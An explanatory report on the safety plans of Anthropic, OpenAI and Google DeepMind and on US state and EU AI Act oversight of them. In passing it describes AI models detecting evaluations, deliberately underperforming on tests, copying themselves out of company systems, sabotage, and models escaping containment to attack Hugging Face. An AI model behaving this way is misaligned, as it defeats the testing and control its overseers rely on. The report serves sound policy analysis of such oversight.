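# Frontier AI companies' safety plans and the regulators who oversee them

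## What a company safety plan is and who oversees it

A company safety plan is a document in which a developer of highly capable AI models explains how it will find, limit and respond to severe risks from those models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish one. Companies began writing these plans voluntarily in 2023, and since 2025 several governments have made them compulsory for frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models. US state laws usually set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training. Companies call their plans "preparedness" or "responsible scaling" policies, while laws call much the same thing a "frontier AI framework" or "Safety and Security Framework".

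Most plans cover the following:

- the risks in scope, usually help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, serious cyberattacks, and loss of human control over a model
- capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stated safeguards fall due
- the tests that show whether a model has reached a threshold, and when the company runs them
- the safeguards themselves, such as filters that block dangerous requests or a release to fewer users
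- security of the model, above all of its weights, the numbers that anyone would need to steal in order to run a copy
- internal decision-making, meaning who reads the test results and who can hold back a release
- incident response, including whom the company tells when something goes wrong
- revision, meaning how often the plan changes and who has to agree

The thresholds matter most, because the safeguards depend on them. Google, for example, set a threshold at the point where a model could cut the cost of a high-impact cyberattack by a factor of ten or more. It also has a lower "early warning" line, which gives it time to prepare safeguards before it needs them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) says that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, had passed the lower line, and that Google thought a revised version might reach the threshold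 within months.

A safety plan applies to all of a company's models. The results for each model appear in a separate model report, which companies often publish as a "model card" and US state laws call a "transparency report".

### National strategy, sector rules and company plans

Safety plans are the most specific of three layers of AI policy. The most general is national strategy, which sets a government's aims for the whole country and usually doesn't bind individual companies. In March 2026, for example, the White House issued a legislative framework that sought a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*). Such a framework can guide Congress but is too general to specify which test result should stop a particular release.

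Sector rules govern one industry, such as banking, health or cars, including the AI used there. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) says a car regulator can reasonably expect an AI-assisted braking system to pass the same test as any other braking system. That works because everybody agrees on what brakes are for. A general-purpose model has no single use to test, and a car regulator has no reason to check whether the model behind a dashboard assistant could help somebody make a pathogen.

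A company's safety plan can specify a dangerous ability, a test for it, and what the company must do if the test shows that a model has that ability. But the plan binds only the company that wrote it. It cannot make a competitor use the same threshold or determine how much risk a country should accept.

### From voluntary plans to state bills

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to a practice that a few developers had already adopted. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, they promised to publish safety frameworks, to define thresholds for "intolerable" risks, and not to develop or deploy models that exceed those thresholds. The update notes to the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) show that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

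Nobody could enforce the promise, and there was already some reason to doubt that companies would keep it. At the previous summit, at Bletchley in England, four major developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who wrote a scientific report for the Seoul meeting, welcomed the commitments but said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them, according to Tech Monitor.

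California's legislature tried to enact a binding law the same year. Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), by State Senator Scott Wiener, was the first bill at state or national level to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models, according to *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025). It would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have been liable if a model caused or materially enabled "critical harms". They would also have had to build in a way to shut their models down fully, and cloud providers would have had to monitor their customers' AI development.

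Each provision had its own opponents. The liability clause created legal risk for developers, and the shutdown clause led to a dispute about open-source models, whose developers do not control the copies that other people run. Cloud monitoring raised fears of surveillance and of business information reaching competitors. Critics also objected to the fixed computing threshold because it might eventually cover routine models and miss smaller, more efficient ones with dangerous abilities. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

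That same month, Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, for advice on governing the technology. Their working group published its final report, with Bommasani and Singer as lead writers, on 17 June 2025. The group endorsed no particular bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach of drawing on what companies know, requiring them to publish more of it, and having outsiders check their claims. It also recommended protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harms after release.

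The argument for checking came partly from history. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, and oil companies documented climate risks internally while misrepresenting them in public. Bommasani and colleagues are careful not to attribute the same motives to AI companies. They also argue on technical grounds that models can often detect when they are being evaluated, so a company's own tests may understate the danger even when run in good faith.

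The main state bills of mid-2025, in California, New York and Michigan, left out SB 1047's liability clause and required large developers to publish their safety plans. In July, Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote that only the Michigan bill required a yearly outside audit of whether the developer followed its plan, and only the New York bill would have barred a release that posed an "unreasonable" risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

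### Why legislators let companies write the plan

Laws of this type are a form of management-based regulation, which requires a company to write its own plan for reaching a public goal, and usually to follow it, without prescribing the measures. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes this approach from rules that prescribe a technology and rules that prescribe a result. One of the paper's main cases is US food safety law, which requires a meat processor to identify the points in production where it can control contamination, set a limit at each, and document what it will do when a reading exceeds the limit. A capability threshold in an AI developer's plan works much like one of these limits.

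In their account, whether to use this approach depends on two conditions. If a regulator can measure the harm cheaply, it should set a standard for results and let companies decide how to meet it. If companies operate alike and their technology is stable, it can prescribe the technology. Management-based regulation makes most sense when neither condition holds, because the companies then know far more than the regulator about what would work.

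Frontier AI clearly fails the first condition, because the outcome to avoid is a rare catastrophe, which an inspector cannot sample. Whether it fails the second is less clear. Coglianese and Crum base much of their argument on the variety of AI, from self-driving cars to cancer screening to social media, but much of that variety disappears once a law covers only the handful of companies that train the largest general-purpose models. The argument from the speed of change still seems strong. Bommasani and colleagues point out that in the months after the SB 1047 veto, developers got large improvements by using more computing power while a model runs, on top of the power they use in training. The computing needed to build a model of a given quality also fell. A detailed rule about training written in early 2024 would have been out of date within about a year.

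Developers also know more about their systems than regulators do, because they run the tests, hold the training data and see which safeguards fail. Coglianese and Lazer add that managers are more likely to see their own organisation's rules as reasonable, which may improve compliance.

This approach risks letting companies set their own standard. Coglianese and Lazer (2001), in an earlier working paper of the same title, acknowledge that this kind of regulation moves policy discretion from the government to the regulated company. The company then has an incentive to write the plan that costs it least, and the knowledge gap that justified the approach makes it hard for outsiders to spot a weak plan. Coglianese and Crum, who favour management-based regulation for AI, warn that companies may "go through the motions" without continuing oversight, and conclude that some form of auditing is necessary.

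Legislators can reduce companies' discretion by prescribing more of what a plan must contain. The criteria need enough detail for an inspector to tell a good plan from a bad one, but very detailed criteria remove the flexibility that was the reason for the approach. Common thresholds would also reduce discretion. At Seoul, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, though this was a promise of future work.

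### What a regulator can do with a plan

Oversight can mean receiving a company's safety plan, reviewing it, approving it, verifying that the company follows it, or punishing a breach. A law can give a central body some of these powers without the others.

Receiving a plan only means keeping it on file. This is still useful because people can later compare the company's conduct with a dated text. Reviewing a plan means the regulator or an auditor reads it and judges whether it is adequate. Review can happen well after the plan takes effect. For example, US food regulators look at a fish processor's plan when they inspect the plant, which may be long after the company wrote it.

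Requiring approval is stronger, since the company cannot put its plan into effect until the regulator consents. Canada has required approval for fish processors' plans, while the United States has not. Coglianese and Lazer attribute the difference to the expense of approving plans in advance for many sites. Expense is less of a problem for frontier AI because there are so few developers. The harder problems are probably finding staff who can judge the plans and keeping up with companies that revise them often.

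Verification means that someone outside the company checks whether it ran the tests it promised and applied the safeguards that the results required. To make similar checks, US environmental agencies can inspect chemical plants unannounced. Private auditors can save a regulator money, but they have a reason to be lenient if the company chooses and pays them. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that in December 2026 Utah legislators were still discussing how to prevent this conflict of interest.

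A company can be punished for having no plan, for having an inadequate one, or for departing from its plan. Massachusetts required companies that used toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but did not require them to carry the plans out. Coglianese and Lazer use a small model to show when requiring only a plan is enough. Let C be the cost of planning, M the payoff to the company from carrying out its plan, and E(M) the payoff it expects before planning.

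- If E(M) is greater than C and M turns out positive, the company plans and acts without any law.
- If E(M) is less than C but M would be positive, the regulator only has to compel planning. The Massachusetts law relied on this case.
- If E(M) is greater than C but M turns out negative, the company plans and then drops the plan unless someone enforces it.
- If E(M) is less than C and M is negative, the regulator has to enforce both steps.

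They think the last case is likely the most common. Catastrophic AI risk plausibly fits it, because outsiders would suffer most of the harm while the developer bears the cost of a delayed release.

In the model, a company that expects the regulator to hold it to an unprofitable plan expects to gain less from planning, so E(M) falls and the company has a reason to plan less or to hide what it learns. An AI developer could most easily avoid being held to its plan by setting a threshold so vague that nobody could prove an AI model had crossed it. A regulator that can punish breaches but cannot review the plan can do little to prevent this.

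In the United States, only state bodies so far hold binding powers over safety plans. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. The main federal attempts to override state AI laws over the past year were an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still under revision at the start of December 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On a panel that Keith covered that week, a Utah legislator doubted that Congress could pass a comprehensive law within twelve months, and a privacy advocate did not expect one. The head of a technology trade group expected some federal movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

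## The plans that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote for themselves

Anthropic published its first safety plan in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three have since rewritten their plans. The plans differ mainly in what the company must do once a model has a dangerous ability, and in how much it can decide for itself at that point.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

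The current text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It has four capability thresholds:

- a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons of a known kind
- a model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon, with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse
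- AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely
- AI can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams (for now Anthropic tests this only for AI research)

There is no threshold for cyberattacks, the category that has mattered most at OpenAI this year.

For each threshold, the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it doesn't promise to do alone. For known weapons, Anthropic says it will keep its existing AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include filters on dangerous requests, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security controls. For new weapons, it says it will extend those protections to more uses. Its recommendation to the industry is much stricter and would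 probably require security that can withstand well-resourced attackers. For sabotage, the company mainly says it will describe its models, its monitoring and the remaining risk in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months.

Anthropic has defined the research threshold most precisely, but has had to revise the definition twice this year. It would reach the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also reach the threshold if AI progress doubled in speed, automation plausibly explained much of the doubling, and the trend seemed likely to lead to even faster progress.

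Doubling here means making two years of normal progress in one year. Because progress compounds, this takes much more than twice the usual annual gain. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses 3 times as much computing power and its methods become 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so that is roughly the gain needed in one year at double speed. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

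Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and decide what it means for development and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report.

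Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Trust. The company has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give advance notice. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, appears to be the latest published text. It has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible to be tracked. OpenAI keeps a separate list of risks that it doesn't yet know how to test well, such as models that copy themselves without permission or deliberately do badly in tests.

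OpenAI sets two levels for each tracked category, High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have safeguards in place before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation, but management decides. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a further safety review each time a model moves from research to employee use and from employee use to public release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which leaves it room to skip that review.

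Version 2 gave OpenAI more freedom than the original plan did. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk". Under Version 2, it could release a model rated High with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing even one rated Critical if a competitor had already released something similar. The Decoder adds that OpenAI could adjust its requirements in this way only if overall risk did not increase. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and instead addressed it through its terms of service.

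*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, credits the company with thinking more clearly about how tests and safeguards fit together, and with covering the risk that a model misbehaves while employees use it internally. It objects that the framework generally doesn't specify a level of assurance for the safeguards. A company that promises "sufficient" safeguards commits to very little if it doesn't say how sure it must be that they work.

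In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit the laws of California and the EU, though OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation. The new document covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a Tracked Category in the Preparedness Framework. Legal requirements may therefore have led OpenAI to restore something close to the persuasion category it had dropped a year earlier.

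Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its safety plan again because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds in a document that largely dated from 2023.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April, and the company had listed no newer version by late July. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. They cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined category for automated AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend).

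Google DeepMind promises to check throughout a model's life whether it has reached these critical levels, and to prepare safeguards in advance. It involves outsiders "where required or appropriate". In the post that introduced version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) said it also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels in some categories, presumably for abilities that need watching before they become critical.

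It is less clear who decides whether to release a model. According to ConductAtlas, a site that monitors companies' terms, an internal governance body must approve a model before broad release. That body reviews a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new tracked levels and a stricter security standard but calls the governance section thin. It also finds that the plan still relies on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. Version 3.1 was the first that Google DeepMind published without a press release, although the company added a note about it to the post on version 3.0.

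| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 3.4 (July 2026) | 2 (April 2025), rewrite under way | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Risks | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research and misalignment |
| Thresholds | Four, two of them for weapons | High and Critical in each category | Critical Capability Levels, plus tracked levels in some categories |
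| What a threshold triggers | Stated protections and reporting; delay only in certain competitive situations | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development | Safeguards, and an approved safety case before broad release |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes board and Trust | Management, advised by an internal group | An internal governance body |
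| How the plan changes | Board approves after consulting the Trust | Company revises it, and may adjust requirements after a competitor's release | Company revises it |

### How OpenAI applied its cyber threshold

OpenAI's cyber category is a useful test because the company went from High to Critical in about seven months, under the same text.

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the system card. It was the company's first launch at that level. Choosing the higher level in an uncertain case appears to have been OpenAI's own judgement. The choice meant that OpenAI had to have safeguards in place before release, because its plan requires them for any High model.

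On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, was at the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems on its own, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before the announcement, based on recent internal tests and the opinions of experts.

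This finding was preliminary, and OpenAI stressed that it had not classified Astra as Critical. It still paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection of the model's weights. The plan requires safeguards during development once a model is Critical, so OpenAI was acting on the possibility that Astra would qualify, before the plan required it to. It had done the same in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology.

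Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that on 18 August some Astra work was still on hold, as was OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. The threshold was only one reason for these pauses, because OpenAI was also tightening its security after failing in July to contain models that went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

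OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, in a post called *Path to Astra*. From then on, OpenAI's safety plan clearly required safeguards during development, and the company had already begun to introduce many of them. On 3 September, OpenAI started releasing the model to a limited set of organisations, with wider access to follow. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the full cyber capabilities.

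OpenAI mostly used its own judgement in deciding how to release the model. Its plan called for adequate safeguards, but the company chose which customers came first, which requests to block and how much evidence was enough. It had also said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate the model before deployment. Only two days passed between designation and release, so the public could hardly check whether the safeguards met a standard set beforehand or whether OpenAI had adjusted the standard to fit them.

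The threshold seems to have forced OpenAI to make a decision. Without a written definition of Critical, the company would have had less reason to stop work in early August, and outsiders might not have known it had a decision to make.

### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026 and dropped its best-known promise, which was not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. An earlier version allowed Anthropic to deploy a model that had passed a threshold only after it had put the required safeguards in place and assessed the model again. However, if Anthropic could not introduce the safeguards immediately, it could first take interim steps to reduce the risk.

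Under the new policy, Anthropic commits to delaying a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the automated research threshold, in two situations that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, though it can stop waiting if it loses its lead. If every competitor at that level has strong safety measures, Anthropic must delay until it at least matches them.

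That leaves out the case where a competitor is close behind and careless, which seems quite likely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pointed out that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The clear lead that the policy describes may therefore be rare. Anthropic does write that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

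Anthropic revised its pledge mainly because of a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses to build safeguards while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* quotes the company's admission that only parts of its original strategy had worked. Anthropic had hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies and that these would become industry standards or inform laws.

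The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that some of this happened, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind did write plans and states did pass laws that drew on the idea. But he argues that people had relied on the old promises, and that breaking them makes later agreements between companies or with governments harder to reach. He credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance.

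In a follow-up post, thezvi notes that Anthropic describes its industry recommendations as what it would take to keep catastrophic risk low. He argues that if Anthropic does less than it recommends, its own analysis implies that it isn't doing enough. He reads version 3.0 as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

Anthropic's argument is hard to dismiss if its competitors really would carry on, but every company can use it. OpenAI's clause on competitors' releases rests on similar reasoning. Google DeepMind, in ConductAtlas's summary, makes the related point that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the whole industry adopts them. A rule that bound all developers would remove the excuse. Anthropic recommends such a rule in its policy, with third parties deciding who has to argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough.

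### The research threshold in November 2026

Within nine months Anthropic had to apply the new policy to its most serious threshold, the one for automated research. On 10 November 2026, shortly before its stock market debut, it told the US securities regulator that it had met this threshold. The filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), based this on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. A day earlier, Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that the company expects as well as one that it observes.

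Anthropic's Risk Report of August put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, saw a private version and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not yet". According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, also at METR, read her colleagues' wider study and thought that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

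So well-informed people can disagree even about a numerical threshold. The public has less information, since Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models. Anthropic also controls the definition. In version 3.4, a week before the date that METR's review concerns, it settled one disputed case itself by specifying that the threshold does not count as crossed if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. That may well be a sensible reading.

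Meeting the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to pause. The company must pursue ambitious security research, assess its models' alignment, and submit its Risk Reports to at least one outside reviewer. It must also log all critical development work and use AI to check the logs for problems. Finally, it must become better at finding ways past its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed a version of this last goal for its weapons filters in October, almost three months early.

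On 30 November Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, paused the general release of the company's new advanced models and moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using newly trained models to help research their successors. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the company had postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were not strong enough, and was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work.

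Amodei said publicly that no specific incident had caused the training delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the measures as voluntary first steps towards a law he would like to see. Because they are voluntary, Anthropic can end them when it chooses. The company may yet write some of them into its plan. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* relays a report that Anthropic is considering another update to the plan, to preserve human control over the development of new models.

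### What the text of a plan can show

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, compares the text of twelve published plans, including those of Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. It goes through them component by component, beginning with capability thresholds, and does not grade them.

Grades based on a comparison like METR's could show whether a company has defined its thresholds, named a decision-maker and explained how it may change its plan. They could also reveal gaps, such as Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold or OpenAI's failure to say how sure it must be that safeguards work. But grades would become outdated quickly. METR's comparison uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so a high grade for the pledge in that version would have been out of date after February 2026.

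The text of a safety plan cannot show whether the company followed it. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists several ways in which it fell short of its plan in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the plan called for. Anthropic judged that the risk was minimal, and then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Critics have alleged that OpenAI breached its published commitments.

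A grade based only on a plan's text can also be too harsh on the company, because it does not count precautions that the plan does not clearly require. OpenAI restricted work on Astra before its plan clearly required it to, and Anthropic delayed training although its plan did not require the delay.

Under its policy, Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer does not assess whether the resulting decisions were safe.

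## The European Union: plans submitted to the AI Office

In the European Union, most frontier developers send their safety plans to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act's heaviest duties for model developers apply only to models with "systemic risk". These are the most advanced general-purpose models, whose abilities could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Under Article 51, a model normally counts as having systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the usual threshold in US state law.

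Article 55 gives the companies that develop such models four duties:

- test the model, including with adversarial tests that try to provoke dangerous behaviour
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack and theft

The requirement for a safety plan comes from the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, not from Article 55, which doesn't mention one. Independent experts wrote the Code to help companies comply with the law, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the four duties in Article 55 into ten commitments, the first of which is to adopt a "Safety and Security Framework".

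The legal duties have applied to companies since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, companies have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A recent amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change these dates.

### What the plan must contain

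A company that signs the Code promises a plan that is at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond accepted best practice. The plan must contain:

- the points during development at which the company will run quick extra tests, set for example by time or computing power
- the risk tiers it uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable, with reasons
- the safeguards it would need at each tier
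- forecasts of when its models will pass the next tier
- whether and how governments or other outsiders influence its decision to go ahead
- who in the company is responsible for which risk
- how the company updates the plan

"Risk tier" is another term for a capability threshold. The Code requires tiers to be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. Companies must set tiers for four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to critical infrastructure or democratic processes, but can judge those by other criteria where tiers aren't suitable.

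Some of these requirements go beyond the companies' own plans. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no threshold for cyberattacks, but Anthropic signed the Code, so the plan it gives the AI Office must include a tier for them. The Code also requires a tier that the company's models haven't reached. OpenAI has already placed Astra at Critical in cybersecurity, the higher of its two levels, so it may no longer have such a tier unless it has defined a higher level elsewhere.

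When a company compares a model with its tiers, it must add a safety margin to allow for tests that underestimate the model, abilities that improve after the test, and safeguards that users get around. Under Measure 4.2, the company may go on developing, selling or using the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again.

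Measure 4.2 has no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful, although Anthropic and OpenAI have both written something like one into their own plans. But the company writes its own criteria for "acceptable", and only has to describe and justify them. It could try to write criteria that take its competitors' behaviour into account, and the AI Office would have to decide whether the justification was good enough.

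### Forecasts of the next tier

Under Measure 1.1(2)(c) of the Code, a company estimates, for each risk that has tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. Most safety regulation does not call for companies to forecast their own progress.

OpenAI's cyber category shows how this would work. The company first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. If its EU plan uses the same levels, it then had to estimate when it would have a model above High. It announced a Critical model about seven months later. If OpenAI had forecast "within a year", the AI Office would have had a reason to ask in the spring which safeguards would be ready. With a forecast of 2029, the AI Office would have learned after the announcement that OpenAI was badly underestimating its progress.

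The company can give a range or a probability distribution instead of a single date, for example a 20% chance by March and a 60% chance by December. It can draw on surveys and on estimates made jointly with other companies, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. After releasing a model, it must use its best efforts to gather evidence that would improve the estimates. At the fourth meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about the use and behaviour of released models could support monitoring and risk assessment, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

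The forecasts are useful mainly because safeguards take time. A company can't secure its model weights against a stronger class of attacker in a few weeks, and outside testers need notice. Google's "early warning" line serves a similar purpose, but it is triggered by a test result, while a company can make a forecast before the model exists. The AI Office also receives forecasts from several companies and can compare them.

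A company that expects more scrutiny near a tier has an incentive to forecast a late date for reaching it. The Code treats information about future developments as subject to change, so a wrong forecast is probably not a breach in itself. Measure 1.1 also does not require the company to compare its old forecasts with what happened, though that comparison would be the simplest way to expose a habit of forecasting late dates.

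The AI Office at least receives the plan without redactions, whereas the public cannot read the forecasts for future models that Anthropic removed from its Risk Report.

### From the plan to the release

Suppose a company plans to release its first model of this kind in the EU on Monday 30 November 2026. It must approve its safety plan at least two weeks before release, so by 16 November, and no later than four weeks after it notified the Commission of the model. It then has five business days to give the AI Office access to the plan, so the Office gets it by 23 November at the latest, at least a week before the release.

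The model report is due by the day of the release. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days later, on 21 December. In the meantime, the company must provide an interim report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable and describes any developments that materially change them. The model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the Office sees the full test results.

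The company never has to wait for the AI Office's consent. The Office receives the plan before release but will do most of its reviewing afterwards.

In the model report, the company must justify its decision to go ahead with the model, list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain who made the decision and how. It must report all test results that matter for understanding the risks, along with the methods and scoring, and attach at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more. Random selection makes it harder for a company to show only its best examples, and a reviewer reading the samples can notice, for example, that the model refused a task it was able to do.

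Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one that has already gone through the process or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The company chooses the evaluators, who must be independent of its finances and management, and explains its choice in the model report. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It also requires companies to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and forbids retaliation against those who publish their findings responsibly.

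Companies must keep both documents up to date. At least every 12 months, they must assess whether the safety plan is still adequate and whether they have followed it. They must do this sooner if, for instance, a serious incident or a near miss suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable. Every new version of the plan needs a changelog that explains what changed and why. Companies normally send the AI Office an updated model report for their most capable models at least every six months. If a company changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier justification, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change.

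The public sees less than the AI Office does. Companies publish summaries of the plan and the model report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive details.

### When something goes wrong

The time a company has for its first incident report depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
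- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying itself out of the company's systems
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights

The time limit for the first report starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm is enough. The first report covers the harm, the model, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. The final report, with a root cause analysis, is due within 60 days of the resolution. A company may also have to report the same event to US states, under different deadlines.

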